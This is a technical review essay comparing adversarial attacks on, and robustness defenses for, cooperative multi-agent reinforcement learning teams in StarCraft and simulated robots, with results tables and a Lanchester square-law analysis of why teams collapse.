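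For the perturbation, Chen and colleagues chose Carlini and Wagner's method, which Lin and colleagues had considered and set aside. The attacker looks for the altered observation $\tilde{o}$ that minimises

$$\lVert o - \tilde{o} \rVert + \max\left(\max_{a \neq \tilde{a}} Z(a \mid \tilde{o}) - Z(\tilde{a} \mid \tilde{o}),\; 0\right).$$

The first term is the Euclidean distance between the true and the altered observation. $Z$ is the stand-in's raw score for an action, so the second term measures how far the harmful action's score is below the highest score among the other actions. In the earlier example, where shooting scores 5.0 and walking away 2.0, the second term starts at 3.0 if the attacker wants the Stalker to walk away. It falls to zero once walking away has the highest score, and from then on the search only shrinks the change to the observation.

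Carlini and Wagner multiply the second term by a constant. Chen and colleagues leave it out of their formula, though their code may include it. Without the constant, the search may return an unchanged observation. For example, if the attacker could change only one feature, and raising it by one unit closed the gap by 0.35, each unit of change would add 1 to the first term and subtract 0.35 from the second, so the total would be lowest with no change.

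The method also spreads the change over many features. Suppose that changing any one of 96 features by one unit closes the gap by 0.2. The smallest Euclidean change that closes a gap of 3.0 then moves every feature by about 0.16. This change has a small L-infinity norm, but its L1 norm is 15, nearly twice the 8.33 that Lin and colleagues report for their strongest attack. Chen and colleagues report only the L-infinity norm and Lin and colleagues only the L1 norm, so we can't tell which attack alters an observation less.

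### What changing the victim achieved

The next table gives AdapAM's results on the same teams, again as the percentage of battles won and the average reward. It also includes results for the attack that Chen and colleagues credit to Zhou's 2024 work, and for random noise added to every unit's observations, which they credit to Guo and colleagues.

| Attack on the QMIX team | 1c3s5z | 8m | bane_vs_bane | 27m_vs_30m |
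| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 attack, fixed victim | 25% / 13.68 | 32% / 14.56 | 43% / 16.02 | 47% / 16.78 |
| Victims found by differential evolution | 0% / 10.34 | 17% / 12.36 | 30% / 14.63 | 31% / 14.94 |
| Random noise on every unit | 0% / 9.36 | 6% / 11.08 | 16% / 12.25 | 23% / 13.19 |
| AdapAM | 0% / 9.02 | 0% / 9.57 | 22% / 13.21 | 28% / 13.87 |

Under AdapAM, the teams on the two smaller maps won no battles, and their rewards were close to those on 2s3z in 2020. The reported changes on these maps, between 0.12 and 0.19, were smaller than those in the 2020 attack. On the two larger maps, the teams still won between a fifth and a third of their battles.

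Adding noise to every unit's observations did slightly more damage than AdapAM on the larger maps. Zhou and Liu found that noise of up to 0.1 on one or two units did almost nothing, but here the noise reached 0.33 to 0.39 and affected the whole team. With 24 or 27 units, slightly degrading every unit's view seems to hurt more than precisely misleading one unit at a time.

The 2020 attack was the weakest in all eight environments, but its gap with AdapAM was much narrower outside StarCraft. The drop in reward it caused was 46% to 59% of the drop AdapAM caused on the StarCraft maps, and 82% to 89% in football and the particle tasks.

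One possible reason is that StarCraft units can die. An attacker with only one victim loses all influence when that unit dies, or has to keep it hidden and out of the fight. An attacker who can switch victims can keep misleading the team until the battle ends. There is less to gain from switching in the football and particle environments, where agents stay in play. Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the two attacks also differ in how they alter the observation.

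Chen and colleagues' 0% win rate on 8m is surprisingly low next to the 84% that Zhou and Liu's team kept under attack. Both attacks misled one Marine at a time in a QMIX team, and both changed features by about 0.1. Zhou and Liu took a single gradient step and estimated the damage as if normal play followed, while AdapAM refines its perturbation and trains its selection policy on the results of its own attacks. These advantages could account for much of the difference, but the teams also differed, and Chen and colleagues don't report the spread across training runs.

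Chen and colleagues describe their setting as strictly black-box, and AdapAM does not need access to the victim's parameters. But like RTCA, it needs the full state of the battle and the ability to alter any unit's observation at any moment. During training, the attacker must also control the environment and run many practice battles with the real team.

### Back to 2s3z with one Stalker

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to the original conditions, with a QMIX-trained team, the 2s3z map, and one Stalker as the victim. The paper is mainly about AAT, an attack designed for single agents that play Atari games or control simulated bodies. The StarCraft experiment tests whether AAT also works against a team.

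AAT is a four-stage attack that uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to process a sequence of states, actions and earlier perturbations. A transformer weighs the earlier items in a sequence when producing the next one. The idea is that perturbations that build on one another can mislead an agent more than separate ones.

1. The attacker runs simpler attacks against the target and records the results. In the main experiments the researchers collected 40,000 games, a fifth of them from random noise and the rest from FGSM and three other methods.
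2. Two networks learn to estimate each recorded perturbation's advantage, meaning how much better it worked than could be expected in that situation.
3. The transformer learns to produce perturbations that lead to the desired actions while staying small. It reads the history through three windows of different lengths, such as the last 5, 10 and 20 steps.
4. During the attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state. The transformer takes this prediction as a request and produces a perturbation to match.

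The advantage $A$ could be badly overestimated for rare situations, so the researchers replace it with $A/(1+\lambda|A|)$, which keeps one extreme estimate from dominating the choice of perturbation. With $\lambda = 1$, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09, while an advantage of 10 becomes 0.91.

AAT needs no gradient during the attack. On games and simulated bodies, it took 1.5 to 2.6 milliseconds to produce a perturbation, while FGSM took 4.3 to 9.6. A recurrent StarCraft agent seems a natural target for an attack that plans over time, because each false observation affects its memory. The 2020 attack tracked that memory only to compute the current gradient, not to plan later steps.

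On 2s3z, AAT lowered the team's reward and win rate more than five other attacks, including PAAD, which Zhou and Liu had also tested. The researchers claim that it also lowered the reward more than the version of the 2020 attack that they call FGSMLW, but they don't claim this for the win rate. If both attacks brought the win rate close to zero, there would have been little room for a difference in wins. The results appear in a chart, and the text gives no figures for them.

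The name FGSMLW matches the combination of gradient-sign perturbations with the LW rule. In 2020 this was the weakest of the targeted attacks that Lin and colleagues highlighted. It left the team with an average reward of 11.63, compared with 9.38 under d-JSMA with OWR. An attack could therefore lower the average reward by two points more than FGSMLW and still do less harm than d-JSMA had done six years earlier.

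The experiment improves on the original in one respect, by averaging its published results over ten random seeds, whereas Lin and colleagues seem to have trained a single policy for each rule. It isn't clear whether the ten seeds cover ten separately trained QMIX teams or ten runs against the same team. Only ten separate teams would show whether the collapse of the 2s3z team in 2020 was typical.

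### Simulated robots

*Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* tested the 2020 attack furthest from its original setting. It used teams in multi-agent MuJoCo, a simulator in which several agents jointly control one robot body. In the Ant environment, for example, four agents each control one two-jointed leg and earn more reward the better the robot moves. The teams trained with MADDPG, a method for continuous actions such as how strongly to turn a joint.

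Lin and colleagues used JSMA to raise one action's Q-value above the others. This doesn't work with continuous actions, because the agent's network outputs the action directly instead of a list of Q-values. The researchers kept the first half of the attack, training an adversarial policy for one million steps to minimise the team's reward. They replaced JSMA with several steps of FGSM to move the agent's output towards the adversarial policy's choice.

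Their own attack, c-MBA, needs no adversarial policy. The attacker instead trains a model of the robot's physics, which predicts the next state from the current state and the agents' actions. The attacker then picks a failure state, such as an Ant with zero forward speed, and searches for the perturbation that brings the predicted next state as close to it as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta s}\; d\left(f(s_t, a_t),\, s_{fail}\right), \qquad a^i_t = \pi^i(s^i_t + \Delta s^i), \qquad \lVert \Delta s^i \rVert_p \le \varepsilon.$$

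Here $f$ is the learned model, $d$ is a distance, $s_{fail}$ is the failure state, $\Delta s^i$ is the change to the victim's input and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size of that change. The other agents receive true inputs. If the failure state is unknown, the attacker can use the state that followed the lowest reward in the recorded data, which worked as well as or better than the failure states the researchers chose.

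On the Ant robot, with no feature moving by more than 0.05, c-MBA reduced the team's reward by 66% more than the adapted 2020 attack did. The adapted attack still did much better than random noise, which achieved less than a fifth of c-MBA's reduction.

The adapted attack did worse on a cheetah-like robot with six agents and a limit on the L1 norm. At one setting, c-MBA did up to 156% more damage than the adapted attack, but only up to 37% and 42% more than two kinds of random noise. These are the largest gaps and may come from different agents, but they suggest that the adapted attack was weaker than noise there. The adapted attack barely worked in a task where particles move around landmarks, because the adversarial policy never learned to lower the team's reward effectively.

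That last failure points to a dependency in the attack, whose first half works only if ordinary reinforcement learning can find a harmful way for one agent to behave. This was easy on 2s3z, where the team loses almost every battle if one Stalker simply acts at random. When one agent has little influence, the search may find no harmful behavior, and the second half then has no useful action to aim for.

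The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the adapted attack. The researchers ran it in two variants, one with an adversarial policy trained for the agent under attack and one that always used the policy trained for the first agent. The 66% figure appears to refer to the second variant. A policy trained to make the first leg trip the robot may work poorly when the attack is on the third leg.

The c-MBA researchers also object that training an adversarial policy is impractical because it takes many samples and requires full control of all the agents. But Lin and colleagues needed to control only the victim, since its teammates kept playing normally. For c-MBA, the researchers collected a million steps of data, as many as the adversarial policy's training took, and some came from agents acting at random, which also requires control over them. A test on the Ant robot better supports their objection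 about samples, because a model trained on only 200,000 steps worked about as well.

### The original experiment remains unrepeated

No published study appears to have exactly repeated the original experiment, in which the victim was one Stalker in a QMIX team on 2s3z, OWR chose its actions and d-JSMA altered its observations. Lin and colleagues don't appear to have released their code.

The first half of the attack, learning how one unit can do the most harm, has better independent support. Guo and colleagues' traitor is one example. Another comes from *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Liu, McCalmon and colleagues trained a policy to minimise a team's total reward by controlling one agent's actions. They tested this and three other attacks on a QMIX team in StarCraft II and on MADDPG teams in two particle tasks. Across all these tests, the attacks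 reduced the reward by 33% to 89.6%.

Training OW or OWR requires the team's reward at every step, which an outsider may not know. Liu and colleagues also removed this requirement of the 2020 attack by estimating the reward function from recordings of the team's behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning. They leave observations unaltered because they doubt that an attacker can usually rewrite another agent's input. In their example, a pedestrian can step into a self-driving car's view but can't make a building disappear from its camera image.

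The untested part is the second half, the claim that d-JSMA can make the Stalker follow a harmful policy almost perfectly. Anyone repeating it has to fill in several details that Lin and colleagues leave open, including which network supplies the Q-values in OWR's penalty and whether altered features stay within their valid range.

A test that takes less work would avoid the first of these problems. In 2020, d-JSMA also cut the team's win rate to 0% with the simpler LW rule, which needs no adversarial policy. A researcher could train several QMIX teams on 2s3z from different random starts and attack one Stalker in each with d-JSMA and LW, with and without a limit on how much each feature may change. This would show how often the win rate collapses, and whether that depends on changes no real battle could produce.

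## Teams trained or monitored to withstand a misled unit

Lin and colleagues ended their 2020 study with two untested ideas for protecting a team. One is for each agent to estimate its teammates' action values or reward function and use the estimate to spot a malicious teammate. The other is to treat every agent as a potential adversary during training, so that the rest learn to react when one misbehaves. Researchers have since tried versions of both, and have also trained the agents' own networks to resist false observations, which would stop the 2020 attack at its second step.

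### Training on false observations

In *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, Weiran Guo, Zhou, Liu and two others applied four techniques from single-agent learning to QMIX, all of which expose the team to false observations during training.

- FGSM training alters each observation with one untargeted gradient step, and QMIX learns from the battles that follow.
- Policy regularization starts from a finished QMIX team and adds a penalty to its loss whenever a small change to an observation could make an agent switch actions.
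- ATLA training uses the attack of that name that Zhou and Liu also tested, with the team and the attacker taking turns to learn.
- PAAD training also alternates, but its attacker, like that of 2020, picks a harmful action before it looks for the perturbation.

The penalty in policy regularization adds up, over agents and observations, the quantity

$$\max_{\tilde{o}}\,\max_{a \neq a_*}\left[Q(\tilde{o}, a) - Q(\tilde{o}, a_*)\right],$$

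where $a_*$ is the agent's best action given the true observation and $\tilde{o}$ is any altered observation within the limit. Suppose shooting is the best action, and the worst permitted change brings its Q-value down to 4.5 while stopping rises to 4.8. The quantity is then 0.3, and training pushes it down until shooting stays ahead. A floor on the penalty keeps training from widening the lead forever.

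The researchers used four small maps: 2m_vs_1z (two Marines against one Zealot), 3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z. They altered every agent's observation at every step, in training and in testing, by up to 0.2 per feature on the first three maps and 0.05 on 2s3z. The table gives the percentage of battles won without an attack, then under the PAAD attack.

| Training method | 2m_vs_1z | 3m | 3s_vs_3z | 2s3z |
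| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary QMIX | 100 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 2 |
| FGSM | 87 / 85 | 92 / 77 | 100 / 84 | 100 / 94 |
| Policy regularization | 100 / 77 | 34 / 82 | 100 / 82 | 98 / 95 |
| ATLA | 53 / 0 | 90 / 2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 13 |
| PAAD | 100 / 98 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 97 |

Ordinary teams won at most 5% of their battles under the FGSM attack, while teams trained with FGSM, policy regularization or PAAD won at least 94% under the same attack on every map. The ATLA attack was weak. Ordinary teams still won 74% to 90% of their battles against it on three of the four maps, so a trained team's wins against it are little evidence of robustness.

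ATLA also failed as a training method. Its adversary has to produce a full perturbation for every agent at once, and the researchers report that its gradients exploded during training. The robust teams trained for 405,000 steps and the ordinary ones for only 205,000, but the ATLA teams also had the longer training and still won at most 3% of battles under FGSM. This suggests that longer training alone does not explain the difference between the robust and ordinary teams.

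The effect on win rates in unattacked play varied. PAAD training caused no measurable drop, and on 2s3z no method lowered the rate by more than two points. FGSM training lowered it by 13 points on 2m_vs_1z. On 3m, policy regularization cut the unattacked win rate from 98% to 34%, yet the same team won 82% to 97% of games under attack, presumably because it had adapted so closely to altered inputs that it handled true ones poorly.

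These results are encouraging for small perturbations. The test was harsh in that it misled the whole team, but a feature could move by only 0.05 on 2s3z, compared with 0.9 in a single round of Lin and colleagues' 2020 search. This kind of training also has a limit. If an attacker can turn a true observation into one that a real battle would produce, and in which retreating is correct, then an agent that retreats is responding correctly to what it sees. The researchers also don't say whether they trained new PAAD attackers against each hardened team. If the attackers had practised only on an ordinary team, the hardened teams would look safer than they are.

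### Training with hostile teammates

ROMANCE, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, is close to Lin and colleagues' second idea. Its attackers override units' actions during training and leave their observations alone. A team that trains against one attacker may learn only that attacker's habits, so ROMANCE uses a population of them. As *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes the method, the $n_p$ attackers minimize

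$$L_{adv} = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{j=1}^{n_p} L_{opt}(\phi_j) - \alpha L_{div}.$$

$L_{opt}$ falls as attacker $j$, with parameters $\phi_j$, reduces the team's reward. $L_{div}$ measures how differently the attackers behave, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when probability distributions are identical. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much variety counts. Two attackers that send the same Stalker away score well on $L_{opt}$ but badly on $L_{div}$. An evolutionary procedure generates the attackers, and the team trains against them.

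Chen and colleagues ran their attacks on ROMANCE teams as well as ordinary ones. The table shows the percentage of battles the ROMANCE teams won, with the difference from the ordinary QMIX team in brackets.

| Map | No attack | 2020 attack | Direct control (AMI) | AdapAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1c3s5z | 91 (−9) | 29 (+4) | 19 (+2) | 0 (0) |
| 8m | 94 (−6) | 37 (+5) | 22 (−3) | 0 (0) |
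| bane_vs_bane | 90 (−10) | 38 (−5) | 33 (−3) | 24 (+2) |
| 27m_vs_30m | 84 (−10) | 45 (−2) | 37 (−2) | 29 (+1) |

Against the 2020 attack, the differences average out to half a point. The teams lost six to ten points in ordinary play without gaining any visible protection. That loss may be particular to these teams. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained ROMANCE teams that won 98% of unattacked battles on 8m and 99% on 1c3s5z.

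Training against altered actions might not help against altered observations. When a ROMANCE attacker overrides a Stalker's action, the Stalker's network still receives a true observation. Because the network never trains on false observations, nothing in training makes its Q-values less sensitive to the input, and the perturbation that made the Stalker retreat before will probably still do so. The Stalker's memory also remains a mostly accurate record of the battle after an overridden action, but not after a false observation.

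The mismatch between actions and observations can't be the main reason that ROMANCE failed here. Training with hostile teammates should teach the other units to carry on when one goes wrong, however the attacker caused it. Observations play no part in AMI, so the ROMANCE teams should have had an advantage against it, but they won slightly fewer battles than the ordinary teams on three of the four maps.

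The duration of the attack may matter more. According to Lee and colleagues, ROMANCE's attackers learn to strike at critical moments, whereas AMI and the 2020 attack, as Chen and colleagues ran them, act on the same unit at every step. A team that has learned to recover from a few bad moves may not have learned to win with one unit working against it for the whole battle.

### Watching for actions that teammates don't expect

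The other idea from 2020 was to have agents identify the compromised one, which Lin and colleagues suggested doing by estimating values or rewards. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) proposes a method that uses actions instead. While the team trains, each agent also trains a recurrent network to predict the probabilities of its teammates' actions from its own observations. After training, the agent compares a teammate's actions with the predictions to compute a normality score, and a low score marks the teammate as possibly compromised. The method needs no central monitor and assumes that only one agent is compromised.

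Suppose a Zealot's network predicts that a nearby Stalker will shoot with probability 0.7, stop with probability 0.25 and retreat with probability 0.05. One retreat means little, because it would happen about once in twenty steps on average. If the steps were independent, five retreats in a row would have a probability of about one in three million.

The Stalker in the 2020 attack would have been easy for such a detector to flag in one respect, because it walked away from the team at the very start, which is unusual. But it then hid, so a detector that relies on local observations could have evaluated only the first steps of the retreat.

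Chen and colleagues measured how well this method detects attacks on their ordinary QMIX teams. They report the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of attacks that raise an alarm):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

| Map | 2020 attack | Direct control (AMI) | Noise on every unit | AdapAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1c3s5z | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
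| 8m | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| bane_vs_bane | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.66 could mean that the detector caught two thirds of the harmful actions and a third of its alarms were false, or that it caught all of them and half its alarms were false. Whether 0.66 is good depends on how common attacks were among the cases the detector judged, which Chen and colleagues don't report. If half the cases were attacks, a detector that always raised the alarm would score 0.67, and the scores against the 2020 attack would be worthless. If the detector judged nine units separately at every step and only one was a victim, always raising the alarm would score 0.2, and 0.66 would be respectable.

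Attacks on every unit are the easiest to detect. AdapAM is the hardest, perhaps because it keeps changing its victim, so the detector gets little evidence about any one unit. The 2020 attack is slightly harder to detect than direct control, possibly because its perturbations don't always produce the harmful action.

Chen and colleagues' attackers did not train to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the detector could restrict itself to actions that teammates would find plausible. The penalty in the 2020 OWR policy already has a somewhat similar effect, since it discourages actions that the victim ranks far below its favourite. Kazari and colleagues anticipate the problem and claim that their scheme also limits the harm from attacks it can't detect. That seems reasonable, as an attacker confined to plausible actions has fewer harmful ones to choose from. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial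 Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) extended the approach to continuous actions, where the network predicts a Gaussian distribution over a teammate's actions.

Even a perfect detector only identifies which unit has gone wrong, and the team still has to win without that unit. When Lee and colleagues disabled one randomly chosen unit on 2s3z, their ordinary QMIX teams won no battles.

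### Training the team to fight apart

Lee and colleagues built a method for this situation, the Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning framework (IBAL), which they published in May 2026. Instead of looking for the actions that cost the team most reward, its attacker cuts the links between units. At the start of each training battle, it splits the team at random into two groups, the first no larger than the second. It then tries to reduce the mutual information between them, meaning how much one group's behavior reveals about the other's:

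$$I(o^1, a^1; a^2 \mid \tau) = I(o^1; a^2 \mid a^1, \tau) + I(a^1; a^2 \mid \tau).$$

Here $a^1$ and $a^2$ are the two groups' actions, $o^1$ is what the first group observes next, and $\tau$ is the history so far. The first term on the right is large when the second group's actions change what the first group sees, for example when a teammate steps into view. The second term is large when the groups coordinate, for example when they all shoot the same Zealot.

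To shrink the first term, the attacker sets the most informative features of an observation to zero. It finds them with a network that predicts a unit's next observation from the units' actions. If swapping a teammate's real action for one from another moment makes the prediction of a feature worse, that feature carries information about the teammate. To shrink the second term, the attacker replaces the first group's actions with those that reveal least about the second group's actions. In Lee and colleagues' replays, the replacement actions are usually retreats.

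On 2s3z the first group never has more than one unit. The attacker may hide eight features per teammate from that unit, 32 in total, which is the size of the whole teammate block in its observation. If the attacker picks the right features, the unit's observation is the same as if all four teammates were dead or out of range. The attacker also hides the unit from its teammates and overrides its action at every step. About half the training battles have no attacked unit.

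Lee and colleagues can treat the attacker as part of the game because it sits between the game and the team. They prove that a team's value under attack equals its value in a suitably altered game without an attacker, so ordinary QMIX training applies.

They compared IBAL with other robust methods on six SMAC maps. Each method started from a QMIX team that had already trained for one million steps, then trained for ten million more. They averaged the results over five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of battles won on 2s3z. WALL is a QMIX team trained against the Wolfpack attack.

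| Training method | No attack | FGSM on one unit | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One unit disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary QMIX | 97.6 | 58.3 | 53.8 | 39.2 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| FGSM | 96.5 | 95.7 | 62.5 | 61.4 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| ROMANCE | 97.9 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 65.0 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| WALL | 98.9 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 92.7 | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| IBAL | 99.5 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 83.4 | 78.7 | 81.7 |

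Here robust training barely lowered win rates in ordinary play, perhaps because the teams trained far longer than those in the 2023 comparison. Training against altered actions partly carried over to altered observations. Under FGSM, the ROMANCE teams won 76.7% of games, compared with 58.3% for ordinary teams. It didn't carry over on 3m, where the ROMANCE teams won 72.0% and ordinary teams won 76.3%. The FGSM-trained teams' gain against ROMANCE's attackers was smaller than the spread between seeds.

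The last two columns show the largest differences between IBAL and the other methods. Under the interaction-breaking attack, IBAL teams won between 78% and 92% of battles on all six maps, and no other method passed 40%. This attack comes from the IBAL paper, so some advantage is to be expected. Disabling a unit is a fairer test, because IBAL never trains with a unit missing. In that test, IBAL teams won 87.0% of battles on 8m, where ordinary teams won 13.3%, but only 25.0% on 3m, where one Marine is a third of the team.

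The learned behavior is consistent with these figures. On 8m, when one Marine is in trouble, a healthier one moves forward to hold the line. On a map with a Medivac, a flying unit that heals others, wounded units go to the Medivac when the attacker drives it away, then return to the fight.

Lee and colleagues also used SMACv2, a version of the benchmark that varies the units and starting positions between battles. They tested five-unit teams from each of the game's three races. The figures are the percentages of battles won without an attack, with FGSM on one unit, and under the interaction-breaking attack.

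| Training method | Terran | Zerg | Protoss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary QMIX | 61 / 39 / 11 | 45 / 22 / 11 | 55 / 39 / 5 |
| FGSM | 61 / 58 / 17 | 41 / 41 / 27 | 57 / 70 / 8 |
| IBAL | 78 / 65 / 49 | 52 / 42 / 33 | 77 / 62 / 50 |

IBAL did best without an attack for all three races, so learning to cope with broken cooperation may also help in unfamiliar battles. It still lost a substantial part of its win rate under its own attack. Some of the average win rates have standard deviations above 15 points, and IBAL and FGSM training differ negligibly for Zerg teams under FGSM. The SMACv2 comparison leaves out ROMANCE and WALL.

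Lee and colleagues test perturbations of a single agent, but not the 2020 attack. Their untargeted FGSM attack picks a unit at random at every step and moves each feature by 0.1. Ordinary teams won 58.3% of battles on 2s3z under it, close to the 65% that Zhou and Liu found with a similar attack. No test keeps one Stalker as the victim for the whole battle, steers it towards a chosen harmful action, or allows changes as large as those of 2020.

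The interaction-breaking attack and the disabled unit are closer to what the Stalker did under LW, which was to walk off and hide. An IBAL team might well survive that. But under the learned policies of 2020, the Stalker sometimes lured teammates along. IBAL's attacker looks for actions that influence the other units as little as possible, so it gives the team no practice against a unit that draws them away.

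## Why some teams collapse and others do not

QMIX teams have won between 0% and 84% of their battles when an attacker interfered with only one unit. The table compares the main experiments. In the last five rows, the attacker controls or disables a unit instead of perturbing observations.

| Study and attack | Map | Team size | Units attacked | Choice of victim | Limit on the change | Attacker's access | Games | % won, before → after |
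| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues, d-JSMA with OWR | 2s3z | 5 | 1 | one Stalker throughout | no cap, average L1 norm 8.33 | white-box | 100 | 99.8 → 0 |
| Zhou and Liu, RTCA | 2s3z | 5 | 1 | search at every step | 0.1 per feature | white-box, full state | 32 | 97 → 52 |
| the same | 8m | 8 | 1 | search at every step | 0.1 per feature | white-box, full state | 32 | 97 → 84 |
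| the same | 3s5z | 8 | 1 | search at every step | 0.1 per feature | white-box, full state | 32 | 90 → 32 |
| the same | 3s6z | 9 | 1 | search at every step | 0.1 per feature | white-box, full state | 32 | 90 → 35 |
| Lee and colleagues, FGSM | 2s3z | 5 | 1 | random at every step | 0.1 per feature | white-box | – | 98 → 58 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2020 attack | 8m | 8 | 1 | default unit throughout | 0.15 measured | white-box | – | 100 → 32 |
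| the same | 1c3s5z | 9 | 1 | default unit throughout | 0.19 measured | white-box | – | 100 → 25 |
| the same | bane_vs_bane | 24 | 1 | default unit throughout | 0.22 measured | white-box | – | 100 → 43 |
| the same | 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 1 | default unit throughout | 0.23 measured | white-box | – | 94 → 47 |
| Chen and colleagues, AdapAM | 8m | 8 | 1 | learned policy at every step | 0.12 to 0.19 measured | black-box, full state | – | 100 → 0 |
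| the same | 1c3s5z | 9 | 1 | learned policy at every step | 0.12 to 0.19 measured | black-box, full state | – | 100 → 0 |
| the same | bane_vs_bane | 24 | 1 | learned policy at every step | – | black-box, full state | – | 100 → 22 |
| the same | 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 1 | learned policy at every step | – | black-box, full state | – | 94 → 28 |
| Guo and colleagues, FGSM | 2s3z | 5 | all | – | 0.05 per feature | white-box | 32 | 97 → 9 |
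| the same | 11m | 11 | all | – | 0.05 per feature | white-box | 32 | 100 → 0 |
| Lin and colleagues, OWR | 2s3z | 5 | 1 | one Stalker throughout | none, controls actions | black-box | 500 | 99.8 → 0 |
| Guo and colleagues, traitor | 2s3z | 5 | 1 | one Stalker throughout | none, controls actions | black-box | 32 | 97 → 0 |
| the same | 11m | 11 | 1 | one Marine throughout | none, controls actions | black-box | 32 | 100 → 6 |
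| Liu and colleagues, four attacks | 3m | 3 | 1 | one Marine throughout | none, controls actions | white-box or black-box | – | 96 → 0 |
| Lee and colleagues, unit disabled | 2s3z | 5 | 1 | random | – | – | – | 98 → 0 |

A dash marks a missing figure. Most rows differ in several columns, so a difference in results between two studies could have several causes, and comparisons within one study are safer.

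### A missing fighter

A Stalker that walks away takes a fifth of the team out of the fight, and that may be enough to lose the battle without any subtler harm. The engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of such fights during the First World War. Suppose $A$ units fight $B$ identical ones, and every unit destroys enemies at the same rate $k$. Each side then loses units in proportion to the number of enemies still shooting:

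$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -kB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -kA.$$

It follows that $A^2$ and $B^2$ both fall at the rate $2kAB$, so the difference between them stays constant. This is Lanchester's square law. With five units against four, the difference is 25 − 16 = 9. When the smaller side has no units left, the square of the larger side's unit count is 9, so three of its five units survive.

The deaths Guo and colleagues counted in their traitor test provide a check on the square law. By that law, four loyal units should kill two of five enemies, and ten should kill 6.4 of eleven. The MAPPO teams killed 2.13 and 6.31, which is close for such a crude model. The QMIX teams killed fewer, 1.34 and 4.81.

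A team can win even when outnumbered. Samvelyan and colleagues report that QMIX won 97% of battles on 10m_vs_11m, while their handwritten rule won 12%. On this map ten Marines face eleven, and by the square law the enemy should win with four or five Marines left. The trained Marines must therefore get more out of each unit, for example by shooting the same enemy together.

The model can include this advantage by making each allied unit $r$ times as effective as an enemy. The constant quantity then becomes $rA^2 - B^2$, and the sides are evenly matched when $r = (B/A)^2$. The next table gives this value of $r$ for battles that start uneven and for even battles in which Lee and colleagues disabled one unit. IBAL, their training method, gives a team practice at fighting with its units cut off from one another.

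| Battle | Allies against enemies | Break-even advantage | Ordinary QMIX, % won | IBAL, % won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 against 11 | 1.21 | 97 | – |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 against 30 | 1.23 | 49 | – |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 against 6 | 1.44 | 70 | – |
| 8m, one unit disabled | 7 against 8 | 1.31 | 13 | 87 |
| 2s3z, one unit disabled | 4 against 5 | 1.56 | 0 | 82 |
| 3m, one unit disabled | 2 against 3 | 2.25 | – | 25 |

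QMIX teams that trained for a battle at odds of 1.44 won 70% of the time, while teams that trained with full numbers won only 13% at the easier odds of 1.31. So a missing unit defeats a team that has never learned to fight shorthanded, but other teams can still win. Even on 2s3z, the IBAL teams won 82% of battles one unit short. For an ordinary QMIX team on that map, the loss of one unit is enough to explain the 0% win rate in the 2020 result.

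The model also applies to attacks that switch victims. Suppose the attacker wastes one unit's fire at every moment, but all five units stay in the battle. The enemy then loses units at the rate $k(A-1)$, and $(A-1)^2 - B^2$ stays constant. Starting from five against five, it equals 16 − 25 = −9, so three enemies survive again. In this model, wasting a different unit's fire at every step does as much harm as removing one unit.

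Zhou and Liu's attack fell well short of that on 2s3z, where the team still won 52% of its battles. It probably wasted much less than one unit's fire, likely in part because it could change each feature by at most 0.1. StarCraft weapons also need a pause between shots, so misleading a unit during the pause may do the team little harm. An attacker who picks a unit just as it's ready to shoot could waste more than one unit's share of the team's fire.

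AdapAM may have learned to do this. Its selection policy receives the full state, which in SMAC includes the time until each allied unit can fire again. The 8m team won no games under its attack. Lee and colleagues' ordinary teams still won 13% of games on that map with one unit disabled. The two studies used different teams, so this only weakly suggests that attacking a well-chosen sequence of victims does more harm than disabling one unit.

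### The size of the team

If the harm came only from losing one unit, larger teams should suffer less. Results from the 2020 attack and its re-run on larger maps roughly follow this pattern. The attacked team won 0% of battles with five units, 32% with eight, 25% with nine, 43% with 24 and 47% with 27.

Win rates on the large maps still fell more than the square law would suggest. Losing one of 24 identical units gives a break-even advantage of only 1.09, yet the team on bane_vs_bane lost 57% of its battles. The units there aren't identical, and the four Banelings may matter much more than the 20 Zerglings. The QMIX team may also have been fragile, since Samvelyan and colleagues found that QMIX's results on that map varied widely between training runs.

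Zhou and Liu's results suggest that team size is not the main cause. The teams on 8m and 3s5z both have eight units, and the attack, the cap and the number of games were the same. Under attack, the 8m team still won 84% of its battles and the 3s5z team won 32%, a gap of about 16 battles in 32. The mix of units is a plausible reason, because one Marine can replace another more easily than a Zealot can replace a Stalker. The five-unit team on 2s3z also did better than the eight-unit team on 3s5z, though only by about six battles.

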